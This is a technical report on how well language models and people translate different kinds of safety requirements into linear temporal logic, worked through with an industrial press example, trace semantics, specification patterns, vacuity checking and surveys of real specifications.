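# Which Kinds of Safety Requirements Are Hard for Language Models to Formalize Faithfully

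## Four kinds of safety requirement and what a faithful formula is

A safety requirement states what a machine or program must do, or must never do, so that nobody comes to harm. Engineers usually write it first in ordinary language, such as "the press must not move while the guard is open". Software can check such a rule by analysing a model of the system (model checking) or by watching the system run (runtime verification), but only after someone has rewritten the sentence as a formula with an exact meaning, a step called formalization. Specialists used to do this by hand, and researchers now also use large language models for it.

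The checker uses only the formula, not the sentence it formalizes. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, gives the example of synthesis, where a tool builds a controller directly from a formula. If the formula is well-formed but wrong, the tool builds a controller that satisfies it, without reporting an error.

### Traces and operators

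The most common target language is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula accepts a set of traces. A trace is a sequence of system states over time, and each state specifies which atomic propositions (basic statements such as "the guard is open") are true at that moment. For an industrial press, six propositions are enough: *open* and *locked* for the guard, *start*, *moving* and *halted* for the press, and *stop* for someone hitting the emergency button.

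LTL takes "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if-then" (→) from ordinary logic and adds operators for time.

| Operator | Holds in a given state if |
| --- | --- |
| G p (always) | p holds in this state and in every later one |
| F p (eventually) | p holds in this state or in some later one |
| X p (next) | p holds in the next state |
| p U q (until) | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that |
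| p W q (weak until) | p U q holds, or q never comes and p holds for ever |
| p S q (since) | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held in every state after that |

Weak until (W) is only shorthand. Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of ready-made formulas, defines p W q as G p ∨ (p U q). "Since" (S) refers to the past. For example, G(moving → (¬open S locked)) means that whenever the press moves, the guard has not been open since it was last locked. Past operators make some formulas shorter but add no expressive power, as Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) note in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*. They suit runtime monitors, which have access only to past events, and *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification* (2024) uses past-time LTL for all its specifications.

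Standard LTL assumes that traces never end, but the log of a real press does. A variant called LTLf keeps the same symbols but interprets them over finite traces, so F p is true only if p holds at some point before the log ends. A log that stops just after someone hits the emergency button therefore violates "eventually halted", even if the press halted a moment later.

### One press, four requirements

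An *invariant* says that something holds in every state, or in none. The press never moves while the guard is open:

G ¬(open ∧ moving)

A single state is enough to break this. Nothing about the order of events comes into it.

A *response* property says that a reaction follows every trigger. After an emergency stop, the press halts:

G(stop → F halted)

The G applies the requirement in every state, so it covers every emergency stop, not just the first. The F sets no time limit, so a press that halts days after the button is pushed still satisfies the formula. If nobody ever pushes the button, the formula is vacuously true, because an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false.

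A *precedence* property says that one event may happen only after another. The press does not start before the guard is locked:

(¬start) W locked

This formula does not require the press to start or the guard to lock. With U in place of W, the guard would eventually have to lock. The formula also requires nothing further after the guard first locks, which may or may not be what the engineer intended.

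Precedence and response are easy to confuse. *Specification Checking*, a set of teaching slides on these templates, describes response as "like a converse" of precedence. Precedence requires a cause before every effect, and response requires an effect after every cause. In English, the word "only" can make the difference, as in "the press starts after the guard is locked" (response) and "the press starts only after the guard is locked" (precedence).

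A *timed* property puts a number on the delay. The press halts within 200 milliseconds of an emergency stop:

G(stop → F[0,200ms] halted)

Plain LTL has no clock, so the interval after the F belongs to an extension of it. Notations vary. In LAAS's *frac properties*, the property language of a compiler for models of real-time systems, the same idea reads roughly "stop leadsto halted within [0,200]", and a separate keyword, "lasting", covers durations. FRETish, a restricted form of English with a fixed translation into logic, has "within N ticks". One can also stay inside LTL by counting states. If the trace records one state every 10 milliseconds, the deadline becomes

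G(stop → (halted ∨ X halted ∨ XX halted ∨ …))

with the last term carrying twenty X's. The right number of X's depends on the sampling rate, which the English sentence does not mention. None of the other three formulas has that problem.

All of the untimed formulas are instances of specification patterns, reusable templates for common kinds of requirement. Specification Patterns lists each template in five scopes, meaning the part of the trace where the requirement applies: the whole trace, before R, after Q, between Q and R, and after Q until R. (The last two differ when R never arrives: "between" then demands nothing, and "after–until" still applies.) Scopes lengthen formulas quickly. Suppose the ban on moving with an open guard applies only between the beginning and the end of a shift:

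G((begin ∧ ¬end ∧ F end) → (¬(open ∧ moving) U end))

The response rule with the same scope is worse:

G((begin ∧ ¬end ∧ F end) → ((stop → (¬end U (halted ∧ ¬end))) U end))

The scoped invariant has three temporal operators, one more than the unscoped response. So if a study finds more errors on response requirements than on invariants, the difference may be due to scope, unless the study used the same scopes for both.

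### Safety and liveness

Engineers call all four of these "safety" requirements because they all protect the operator's hands. In logic, "safety" has a narrower meaning. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of infinite state sequences and classifies properties by how a sequence can violate them.

A property P is a *safety* property if every trace outside P violates it at some finite point, after which no continuation can undo the violation. Formally, for every trace σ not in P there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation β, form a trace not in P. A property P is a *liveness* property if every finite sequence of states α has some continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

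The invariant is a safety property because once the press moves with the guard open, no later state can undo the violation. The precedence formula is also a safety property, since a start with no earlier lock violates it permanently. The unbounded response is a liveness property. However long the press has kept running after an emergency stop, it could still halt in the next state, so no finite recording proves a violation.

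Adding the deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. Alpern and Schneider do not discuss deadlines, but this follows from their definition, because once 200 milliseconds have passed without the press halting, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. This assumes that the clock in the trace keeps advancing. A translator that drops "within 200 ms" therefore turns a requirement whose violation a runtime monitor can report into one whose violation no monitor can report.

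Some requirements belong to neither class. For example, the strong-until formula (¬start) U locked combines a safety part (no start before the lock) with a liveness part (the lock eventually comes). Using W instead of U for the press drops the liveness part. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

### Faithful, too weak, too strong

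Let A be the set of traces that the requirement's author would accept, and L(φ) the set that the formula φ accepts. The formula is *faithful* if L(φ) = A. It is *too weak* if it accepts forbidden behaviour (a trace outside A), and *too strong* if it rejects permitted behaviour (a trace in A).

Small mistakes can make the formulas for the press unfaithful. Without the G, the response rule becomes stop → F halted, which is too weak because it constrains only emergency stops in the very first state. With U in place of W, the precedence rule is too strong because it rejects a press that stands unused forever with its guard unlocked. Reversing the implication in the response rule gives G(halted → F stop), which is both too weak and too strong. It accepts a press that runs forever after an emergency stop, and it rejects one that halts normally at the end of the day unless somebody hits the emergency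 button afterwards.

A formula that is too strong tends to raise false alarms, which someone eventually investigates. One that is too weak misses violations without raising an alarm, so it looks the same as a correct formula when there is no violation to report.

The definition is hard to apply because A exists only in the author's head, and the sentence may not determine it. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from error, which an observer could easily confuse. A requirement is ambiguous if different experts would defend formulas with different meanings, whereas a formula is erroneous if no expert would defend it. The study collected between 1 and 64 plausible formulas for each of 121 requirements for a mechanical ventilator. A reported error rate therefore measures disagreement with some stand-in for A, and the choice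 of stand-in affects the rate.

### How studies measure faithfulness

The strictest automatic test is logical equivalence with a reference formula. Danso and colleagues use the model checker NuSMV to check whether the language model's formula entails the reference (every trace that satisfies the first satisfies the second) and whether the reference entails the language model's formula. If both hold, the formulas are equivalent. If not, a model checker can find a trace that satisfies only one of them by searching for a trace that satisfies (φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂). For example, a trace in which nothing ever happens distinguishes the U and W versions of the press rule. Mendoza and colleagues build their method on such distinguishing traces, since a person can usually judge one concrete run more easily than a formula.

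When entailment holds in only one direction, it shows whether a formula is too weak or too strong, but the direction is easy to misread. If the reference entails the model's formula but not the reverse, the model's formula accepts everything it should and something more, so it is too weak. Danso and colleagues tested models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that, on average, 24.37% of formulas were equivalent to the reference. The reference entailed the model's formula in 34.45% of cases, and the model's formula entailed the reference in 31.51%. They interpret the gap between the last two figures as a sign of over-specification, meaning formulas that are too strong. By their own definitions, the gap indicates formulas that are too weak, because subtracting the equivalent cases leaves roughly 10% that were only too weak and 7% that were only too strong. The difference is small,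 and many more formulas failed in both directions or did not parse.

Equivalence checking also needs both formulas to use the same propositions. If a model defines a single proposition p for "the press halts after an emergency stop" and writes G p, no tool can compare that with G(stop → F halted). Many studies therefore give the model a fixed list of propositions, which makes scoring possible but removes the part of the task where the model chooses the propositions.

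Expert judgement avoids the restriction. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, let six models choose their own propositions for 15 real requirements and then assessed all 450 resulting formulas by hand. They had written a reference formula for each requirement but used it only as a guide, because an unstructured sentence can have several correct formalizations. But the score then depends on who is judging. One remedy is to have two people judge the same answers and report how far they agree. Greenman and colleagues did this when they sorted mistakes into types, and reached 0.79 and 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

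A language model can also judge whether a formula is faithful. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses one prompt to translate the formula back into plain English and another to compare that English with the original instruction, giving separate verdicts on objects, spatial relations, temporal structure, and negation and quantifiers. This scales well, but the comparison is made in English, whose vagueness caused the difficulty. For example, "The press does not start until the guard is locked" fairly translates both the U formula and the W formula.

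Whatever decides that a formula is correct, most studies of models then report pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct. Its relative pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. With n attempts on a requirement, c of them correct, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Two correct answers out of five give a pass@1 of 0.4 and a pass@3 of 0.9, so the choice of k can make a mediocre translator look excellent. Newcomb and Ochoa consider pass@1 the most relevant figure for industry, because picking the right formula out of several takes someone who can read temporal logic. Mendoza and colleagues count a requirement as solved if any of ten candidates matches any of the plausible formulas, which is a far more lenient test. Their percentages and a pass@1 score do not belong in the same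 column.

A word-for-word match with a reference text is an unreliable measure. The press invariant can be written correctly in many ways, including G ¬(open ∧ moving), G(open → ¬moving) and ¬F(open ∧ moving), but a text comparison accepts only one. Meanwhile, the incorrect formula (¬start) U locked differs from the correct precedence formula by one letter, so a text-similarity score would rate it as nearly perfect. The first problem affected Newcomb and Ochoa's measure of consistency, which was how often a model's repeated attempts at the same requirement had the same form, ignoring only proposition names and harmless parentheses. GPT 5.2 had the highest pass@1 of the six models, 0.83, but the lowest consistency, 0.37, in part because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

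### Kind or wording

These definitions let us test whether the kind of requirement predicts how often people and models get the formula wrong, or whether the error rate depends on something else about the sentence.

A requirement's kind may affect how hard it is to formalize. An invariant like the one for the press needs no reasoning about order, while response and precedence depend on which event comes first, and a deadline adds a time limit and a clock to measure it. But there is also evidence for the rival explanation. Newcomb and Ochoa noted that "structural regularity mattered more than surface complexity". Models did well when the phrases of a sentence mapped directly onto operators, and badly when they had to work out who was permitted to do what. Newcomb and Ochoa chose requirements that covered invariants, eventualities, response and precedence, but they report results for each requirement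 and each model, not for each kind.

Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, attributes mistakes in formalization to English itself. "The press halts when the operator hits the button" can describe a standing habit or a single occasion, and a reader who takes it as a single occasion leaves out the G. "And" often means "and then" in conversation but never in logic. Gordon reviewed wrong translations of five English sentences from an earlier experiment by Greenman and colleagues and could link 12 of 25 student mistakes and 12 of 15 expert mistakes to effects like these. Gordon classified the mistakes alone and after the fact, and concedes that some may have been random slips. Still, confusion between habit and single occasion appeared in translations of all five sentences, including a response rule and a ban on three consecutive red lights.

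The two explanations make different predictions. If difficulty depends on the kind of requirement, models should formalize response rules incorrectly more often than invariants, even when both have the same scope, the same number of propositions and equally plain wording. If difficulty depends on wording, that difference should mostly disappear, and models should make more errors on an invariant with an unstated "always" or an awkward exception than on a plainly worded response rule.

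## How many formulas one sentence can have: a logical analysis of each kind

Each of the four press sentences fits more than one formula, and each trace below satisfies some of a sentence's formulas but not others. Each pair of braces lists the propositions true in one state, and the last state repeats forever.

### Invariants: states, events and exceptions

"The press must not move while the guard is open" became G ¬(open ∧ moving), which treats movement as a condition that lasts. But "move" can also mean "begin to move", which is an event. Chechik and Păun, in *Events in Property Patterns*, define an event as a change of value and write ↑A for the change of A from false to true:

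↑A = ¬A ∧ X A

By this definition ↑A is true in the last state before the change, not in the first state after it. On the event reading, the press rule becomes

G(↑moving → X ¬open)

In the trace { }; {moving}; {moving, open}, the press starts with the guard closed, and then somebody opens the guard while the press is running. This trace violates the state formula but satisfies the event formula, so a translator who picks the event reading leaves the operator's hands unprotected.

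Exceptions open up more choices. Suppose the rule continues "unless the service key is in", with a new proposition *service* for the key. At least three formulas fit:

1. G((open ∧ moving) → service)
2. ¬(open ∧ moving) W service
3. F service ∨ G ¬(open ∧ moving)

Formula 1 suspends the ban only while the key is in. Formula 2 lifts it permanently once anyone inserts the key, so it accepts {service}; { }; {open, moving}, which formula 1 rejects. Formula 3 also allows open-door movement before the key goes in, as long as the key goes in later, so it accepts {open, moving}; {service}, which formula 2 rejects. Each formula also accepts everything the one above it accepts.

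Some rules do work the way Formula 3 does, although it looks absurd for a press. *Considering the Exceptional* (Phan, Avrunin and Clarke, 2008) discusses rules for blood transfusions in a hospital. Under one rule, staff must resume an interrupted transfusion unless the physician cancels the order, and a cancellation anywhere in the trace makes the trace acceptable. Under another, staff must confirm a signed consent form before infusing blood, unless the patient is unconscious and needs the blood. This exception counts only if it comes before the infusion. Both rules use the word "unless", and readers can tell which meaning applies only from knowledge of hospitals.

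### Response: the same instant and repeated triggers

The formula for "after an emergency stop, the press halts" was G(stop → F halted). Since F counts the present state, this formula accepts

{stop, halted}; {moving}

In this trace, someone pushes the stop button while the press is already halted, and the press then starts and runs forever. G(stop → X F halted) rejects this trace because it requires a halt strictly after the button is pushed. But it still accepts {stop}; {halted}; {moving}, where the press halts for one step and then keeps moving. If "halts" means "halts and stays halted", the formula should be G(stop → F G halted), which rejects both traces.

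English also leaves open whether one reaction can answer several triggers. G(stop → F halted) accepts {stop}; {stop}; {halted}, where a single halt answers two stops. To require a halt before the next stop, one could write

G(stop → X(¬stop U halted))

This rejects the trace. Nobody wants such a rule for an emergency button, but "every request gets an acknowledgment" may well mean something like it. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett), the paper behind the Specification Patterns catalogue, warns that neither the response template nor the precedence template guarantees one-to-one matching. No LTL formula can guarantee it when the number of waiting requests has no limit, because the matching requires an unbounded counter.

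The same trace could also record a single long button push by the operator, sampled twice. A recorder running at half the speed would have logged {stop}; {halted}, which satisfies the stricter formula, so whether that formula holds depends on the sampling rate. Chechik and Păun call a formula "closed under stuttering" if repeating a state in a trace never changes whether the trace satisfies the formula. Every LTL formula without X has this property, including the standard response formula. Formulas with X may lack it, and translators tend to use X to describe events.

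### Precedence: strong or weak, strict or not, once or always

For "the press does not start before the guard is locked", the formula was (¬start) W locked, where W is weak until. Strong until (U) would also require the guard to lock at some point. English uses "until" for both operators, and experiments have measured how people misread it.

It is also unclear whether the lock and the start may coincide, as in {locked, start}. The catalogue's answer has changed over time. In the 1999 paper by Dwyer and colleagues, the template for "S precedes P" over a whole trace was

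F P → (¬P U (S ∧ ¬P))

The F P at the front makes the formula true when P never happens, as a weak until would. The ¬P at the end requires S to strictly precede P, a convention the paper states explicitly. The template now in Specification Patterns, ¬P W S, allows S and P to happen at the same time. For the press, the 1999 template rejects {locked, start}, where both hold at once, and the current template accepts it.

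The 1999 paper did not keep to its own convention. Its template for precedence between Q and R is

G((Q ∧ F R) → (¬P U (S ∨ R)))

which accepts a state where S and P are both true. Adding a scope to a requirement therefore changed the answer to a question that had nothing to do with scope. Chechik and Păun, who wanted strict precedence throughout, replaced S with S ∧ ¬P in this template. A translator who copies any of these versions has written a formula that an expert would defend, but an equivalence check against one of the others would count it as an error.

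The most dangerous choice is whether the rule covers every start or only the first. Let *locked* now mark the moment when the bolt goes in, and add *unlocked* for the moment when it comes out. Consider lock, start, unlock, start:

{locked}; {start}; {unlocked}; {start}

The formula (¬start) W locked accepts this trace. The guard locks in the first state, and from then on the formula requires nothing, although the second start happens with the guard unlocked. The past operator "since" repairs this:

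G(start → (¬unlocked S locked))

Whenever the press starts, the guard must have locked at that moment or earlier and must not have unlocked since. The fourth state violates this.

The repaired formula still lets one locking cover many starts, as in {locked}; {start}; { }; {start}. The catalogue's page on the pattern, *Precedence Property Pattern*, notes that its template does not give each consequent an enabling condition of its own either. If every start needs a fresh locking, the formula is

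((¬start) W locked) ∧ G(start → X((¬start) W locked))

which rejects that trace. Phan and colleagues chose this stricter reading for their consent rule, so that each infusion needs its own confirmation.

All of this assumes that *locked* is an event. If it is a condition that stays true as long as the bolt is in, a much simpler formula is enough, the invariant G(start → locked). So the same English sentence can be a precedence property or an invariant, depending on what the lock's sensor reports. This complicates any comparison of error rates by kind, because each sentence must first be assigned to a kind, and that already settles part of the formalization.

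### Timed requirements: what the clock measures

The formula G(stop → F[0,200ms] halted) leaves open the same questions as the untimed response rule, and others about timing. In the table, "original" means this formula.

| Choice | Rival | Trace | Original | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock starts only when the button goes down | G(↑stop → X F[0,200ms] halted) | Button down from 0 to 1,000 ms; press halts at 100 ms, restarts at 300 ms and keeps running | rejects | accepts |
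| Endpoint does not count | G(stop → F[0,200ms) halted) | Hit at 0; press halts at exactly 200 ms | accepts | rejects |
| A second hit restarts the clock | G(stop → (halted ∨ F(0,200ms] (halted ∨ stop))) | Brief hits at 0 and 150 ms; press halts at 300 ms | rejects | accepts |
| Time is sampled | The original, checked on samples taken every 10 ms | Hit from 1 to 4 ms; press never halts | rejects | accepts |

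Under the rival formula in the third row, the press never has to stop as long as a frightened operator keeps pushing the button. That rule would suit a screen that switches off 200 seconds after the last keystroke. In the fourth row the formula stays the same, but the samples miss a short push, so the formula is vacuously true of the recording. *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, by Eisner and Fisman, describes how PSL and SVA, the two standard property languages for hardware, handle sampling with special operators that tie a formula to a particular clock.

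A restricted language can settle such questions in advance. In the property language from LAAS, the writer must choose an open or a closed bracket for each end of a finite interval. FRET, the tool that translates FRETISH, fixes more. According to *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025), "after N time units" means the response does not hold within N units and holds at the next one. An English speaker who says the press may restart "after 200 milliseconds" probably does not mean at exactly 201 milliseconds.

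According to the same paper, FRET defaults to "eventually" when a requirement specifies no timing. Someone who forgets to enter a deadline gets a valid formula and no warning.

### Scopes and changes of value

A scope brings choices of its own. Take the ban on moving with an open guard between the beginning and the end of a shift:

G((begin ∧ ¬end ∧ F end) → (¬(open ∧ moving) U end))

The formula accepts the trace {begin}; {end, open, moving}; { }, where the violation occurs in the state that ends the shift. Dwyer and colleagues include the first state of a scope and exclude the last, partly because this is easy to encode and partly because it was the most common arrangement in the specifications they had collected. To include the last state, the formula would have to end with U (end ∧ ¬(open ∧ moving)), which would make it reject the trace.

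The formula also accepts {begin}; {open, moving}, because the shift never ends. The "after–until" version, G((begin ∧ ¬end) → (¬(open ∧ moving) W end)), rejects it. With "between", a runtime monitor cannot report an open guard until the shift is over, when the warning is useless.

These choices multiply with those of the requirement itself. A FRETISH sentence, for example, requires only a component, the word "shall" and a response (*Plenty to FRET About*, 2026). Scope, condition and timing are optional, so leaving one out is also a choice. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) counts eight scope options, ten timing options and three kinds of condition: no condition, a condition that acts when it becomes true, and one that acts for as long as it holds. Together, these options give 240 templates, before any propositions are filled in. The third kind of condition is a recent addition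 and accounts for 80 of them.

Events increase the number of possible formulas further. Chechik and Păun wanted to verify a model of a production cell whose requirements were about changes, such as a magnet becoming inactive, but the catalogue's LTL templates describe states. When they tried to add events, they faced what they call "an explosion in the number of formulas" because conditions can be states or events, two events may or may not coincide, and each end of the interval can be open or closed. For most of the patterns they extended, they wrote out only four of the combinations per scope.

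They also show what it takes to get one such formula right. Their example is a ban inside an interval whose two ends are events. For the press, with *bad* short for open ∧ moving, their attempts look like this:

1. G((↑begin ∧ F ↑end) → (¬bad U ↑end))
2. G((↑begin ∧ F ↑end) → X(¬bad U ↑end))
3. G((↑begin ∧ ¬↑end ∧ F ↑end) → X(¬bad U ↑end))
4. G((↑begin ∧ ¬↑end ∧ F ↑end) → X ¬(¬↑end U bad))

Attempt 1 replaces the states in the catalogue's template with events. But ↑begin is true one state before the shift begins, so the formula bans bad states too early. Attempt 2 adds an X to fix this and then fails if *begin* and *end* become true together: the shift is empty, but the formula goes on to look for another end. Attempt 3 excludes that case and still overlooks the last state of the shift. It accepts

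{ }; {begin}; {begin, open, moving}; {end}

because ↑end is already true in the third state, where the violation happens. Attempt 4 rejects this trace and is the version they keep. Chechik and Păun add that an operator for "in the previous state" would avoid much of the trouble, but SPIN, the model checker they used, did not support it.

This requirement is an invariant, which should be the easiest kind to formalize. Yet two specialists wrote three wrong versions before reaching the right one. All of the difficulty came from the scope and from treating its ends as events.

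### Turning the choices into questions

In *PROPEL*, Smith, Avrunin and colleagues tried to make these choices visible. They had applied the catalogue's patterns to real requirements and found that the patterns missed important differences in meaning. The PROPEL tool therefore replaces each pattern with a template with options, shown both as a finite automaton (a diagram of states and transitions that accepts or rejects sequences of events) and as a few sentences of restricted English. Choosing an option in one view changes the other.

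Their example is "After the elevator button is pushed, the elevator closes its doors", a response requirement. The template has six options with two settings each. In terms of the press, they are:

| Option | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-arity | May someone hit the button several times before the press halts? |
| Immediacy | May other events come between the button and the halt? |
| Post-arity | May the press halt several times afterwards? |
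| Precedency | May the press halt before the first emergency stop? |
| Nullity | May a run contain no emergency stop at all? |
| Repeatability | Does a later emergency stop require another halt? |

Six options with two settings each give 2⁶ = 64 different response properties. G(stop → F halted) is the one where the answer to every question is "yes". The first five of these answers make the rule more permissive, so anyone who uses the standard template accepts five permissions without explicitly choosing them.

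Smith and colleagues draw a template for precedence but don't say how many combinations it allows. Counting its transition labels the same way as for the response template gives 16. The labels determine whether the enabling event may repeat, whether other events may intervene, whether the action may happen again, and what changes if the enabling event recurs. Any choice about whether the events must happen at all would add to this number. The template for absence, the event version of an invariant, has no options.

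The count is 64 for response, at least 16 for precedence and 1 for an invariant. These counts depend heavily on how PROPEL works, so they are not a reliable ranking of difficulty. PROPEL deals only in events and assumes that two events never coincide. Its counts therefore leave out the choice between state and event, which was the main one for the press invariant, and the question of whether a lock and a start may happen at the same instant. The response count, however, is inflated because two of the six response options are really separate requirements. For example, "The press may not halt before the first stop" is a precedence property, and an engineer who wanted it would probably write it as a separate sentence. PROPEL also has no timed template, so timed requirements can't be included in the comparison.

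Scopes add options here too. The user decides whether a "between" or "after–until" scope can occur more than once in a run. The 2008 extension by Phan and colleagues also lets the user decide whether an exceptional event counts only inside the scope and whether it counts only before a violation. These two choices give four readings of "unless", or two when the requirement covers the whole trace. Those two readings correspond to formulas 2 and 3 for the service key. Formula 1, which restores the ban when the key comes out, is not among them because an exceptional event in PROPEL suspends the rule for the rest of the trace or scope.

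### Why weak formulas pass

Many of the slips above make a formula too weak: the event reading of the invariant, the permanent exemption, the gate on the first start only, and the clock that restarts. A model checker gives little help in finding them. When a system violates a formula, the tool returns a trace of the violation, and an engineer reading it may notice that the formula is wrong. But most tools return no evidence when the system satisfies the formula, as *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* points out.

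Vacuous truth is the best-studied case. Researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported in 1997 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design (cited in Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*). They said a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem. That problem could be in the design, the model of its environment, or the formula, so the 20% is not a rate of formalization errors.

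Software can detect many vacuous passes. The basic method replaces one part of the formula with the constant that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, then runs the check again. In G(stop → F halted), replacing "F halted" with "false" gives G(stop → false), which is equivalent to G ¬stop. If the model also satisfies this formula, nobody ever hits the button in the model, so we can't tell from the first result how the press responds to it. Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes the general idea as a search for properties that would still pass if strengthened.

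The method is simple when the replaced part occurs once. When it occurs several times, as p does in "if p is true now, it stays true in the next state", the original definition of vacuity is unreliable. It calls a part irrelevant if replacing it with any other formula leaves the result unchanged. Adding an unrelated proposition to the model adds formulas to try, which can turn a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one. Later definitions avoid this by letting the part take any pattern of truth values over time, whether or not a formula describes the pattern. Gurfinkel and Chechik extend this fix to branching-time logics. For LTL, their definition agrees with the earlier fix, and detecting a vacuous pass is in the same complexity class as model checking.

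All four press formulas can pass vacuously: the invariant if the guard never opens, the response and timed rules if nobody pushes the button, and the precedence rule if the press never starts. Phan and colleagues raise the related worry that a program can satisfy a rule only because every run triggers the rule's exception. Checking for these cases requires a system to test. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* addresses the harder problem of finding vacuity in a set of formulas before any system exists, as in synthesis.

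A formula can pass every vacuity check and still be too weak. Put an idle state in front of the earlier trace:

{ }; {locked}; {start}; {unlocked}; {start}

Suppose this is the only run of the press. It satisfies (¬start) W locked. Replacing *locked* with "false" gives a formula that bans starting altogether, which the run violates. Replacing "¬start" with "false" gives a formula that requires the guard to be locked from the first state, which the run also violates. Both parts of the formula affect the result, so the pass is not vacuous, even though the second start is unguarded. Vacuity checking compares the formula with the system, and neither shows that the engineer meant the requirement to cover every start.

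### Room for error and rate of error

Counting a sentence's readings shows how many ways a translator can go wrong, but not how often translators do. Perhaps nobody would choose most of PROPEL's 64 response properties, while readers could split evenly between the two readings of "move".

Phan and colleagues' own projects illustrate the gap. Exceptions add only two options to a PROPEL template, yet forgotten exceptions were the most common reason that their properties for medical processes were wrong. Reviews with medical experts did not reveal these mistakes, and the researchers found them only when they tried to verify models of the processes. Verification exposes such mistakes because a rule that omits a legitimate exception is too strong and rejects acceptable runs. The same verification would not have caught mistakes that made a rule too weak, so those could have been just as common.

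## What specification archives and project error records show

Collections of real requirements show how often engineers write each kind, and defect reports show some of the mistakes they make. Dwyer and colleagues assembled the best-known collection to test their own pattern catalogue. They compared 555 specifications from at least 35 sources with their patterns by hand, and 511 (92%) matched one.

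### What people wrote for model checkers

| Pattern | Total | Whole trace | Narrower scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response | 245 | 241 | 4 |
| Universality | 119 | 110 | 9 |
| Absence | 85 | 41 | 44 |
| Precedence | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Existence | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Chains and bounded existence | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| No pattern | 44 | – | – |

Universality means that something always holds, and absence means that it never does, so both are invariants. Existence means that something happens at least once, and bounded existence limits how often it happens. Chains extend response and precedence to sequences of events. The last column adds up the survey's four narrower scopes.

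The response pattern accounts for 44% of the collection, the two invariant patterns for 37% and precedence for about 5%. These shares don't measure how hard each kind is to formalize. Precedence rules may be rare because few systems need them, or because people who needed one gave up on writing the formula and checked something else.

Some rows also mix different kinds of specification. Dwyer and colleagues counted 13 specifications of the form "infinitely often p" under universality because they can be written as "always (eventually p)", but in this report's terms they are liveness properties, not invariants. About one in five of the response specifications differs from the plain template, since 41 forbid a third event between the trigger and the reaction and 8 require the reaction in the next state.

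About 80% of the specifications apply to the whole trace, but the exceptions are unevenly distributed. When the survey's counts are regrouped by kind, 53 of the 204 specifications in the two invariant rows (26%) have a narrower scope, compared with 4 of the 245 responses (under 2%). Dwyer and colleagues noticed that nearly all the scoped specifications were absence, universality or existence, which they point out are the simplest patterns, with a single operator when the scope is the whole trace. Perhaps people added a scope only when the rest of the formula was short. A benchmark that drew its requirements at random from this archive would contain many scoped invariants and almost no scoped responses. If models did equally well on both kinds, there could still be a real difference between them, because the scopes would have made the invariants harder.

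How often people use scopes also depends on the tools they have. The people who ran the survey, with their collaborators and students, wrote 304 of the specifications, 165 before the pattern catalogue existed and 139 afterwards. The share with a narrower scope rose from 5% to 33%. That 33% amounts to about 46 specifications, out of 73 scoped ones in the whole archive. All 139 later specifications also matched a pattern. The catalogue may have let people write properties they already wanted to write, or it may have steered them towards the properties it offered.

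About 10 of the collected specifications were plainly wrong: the formula did not match the English description or made no sense. That is under 2%, but it isn't an error rate for formalization. Some specifications had no English description, and no one can tell whether a sensible-looking formula is faithful without knowing what its author meant. Many came from published papers, so their authors had already had a chance to correct them. Dwyer and colleagues do not report which kinds of specification the 10 were. When the intended pattern was clear, they counted the specification under that pattern.

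The sample is also biased against requirements that existing finite-state verification tools could not handle. According to the Property Specification Patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications*, the web page that documents the collection, the researchers asked in spring 1998 for requirements that such tools might check. They added examples from research papers and from student projects in two runs of Dwyer's graduate course. The catalogue also had no timed patterns.

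One sample entry shows what this can mean for deadlines. It requires that pressing a landing button guarantees that the lift will arrive there with its doors open. The researchers classified it as a response over the whole trace, and its formula sets no time limit. We don't know whether the author wanted a deadline and had no way to write one. (The entry also labels the formula LTL although it uses the operators of CTL, a logic of branching futures. The slip is harmless here, since the LTL version has the same meaning.)

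A later count by the same group gave similar results. *Specifying Temporal Patterns* reports that over 94% of more than 600 specifications matched the patterns and that over 70% were universality or response properties.

### Patterns with a clock

Konrad and Cheng (2005), in *Real-time specification patterns*, analysed timing requirements from several industrial embedded systems and built a catalogue from them. Their restricted English keeps the untimed patterns and adds five with a time bound. Applied to the press, the five look like this:

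| Timed pattern | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Minimum duration | Once the alarm sounds, it sounds for at least 5 seconds |
| Maximum duration | Once the press starts moving, it moves for less than 2 seconds |
| Bounded recurrence | The guard sensor runs a self-test at least every 10 seconds |
| Bounded response | If someone hits the emergency button, the press halts after at most 200 milliseconds |
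| Bounded invariance | If someone hits the emergency button, the press stays halted for at least 5 seconds |

Only the bounded response is a response rule with a deadline. A bounded invariance is closer to an invariant that applies for a limited time after a trigger. Timed requirements therefore have several different structures, and their error rate depends on which ones a study includes.

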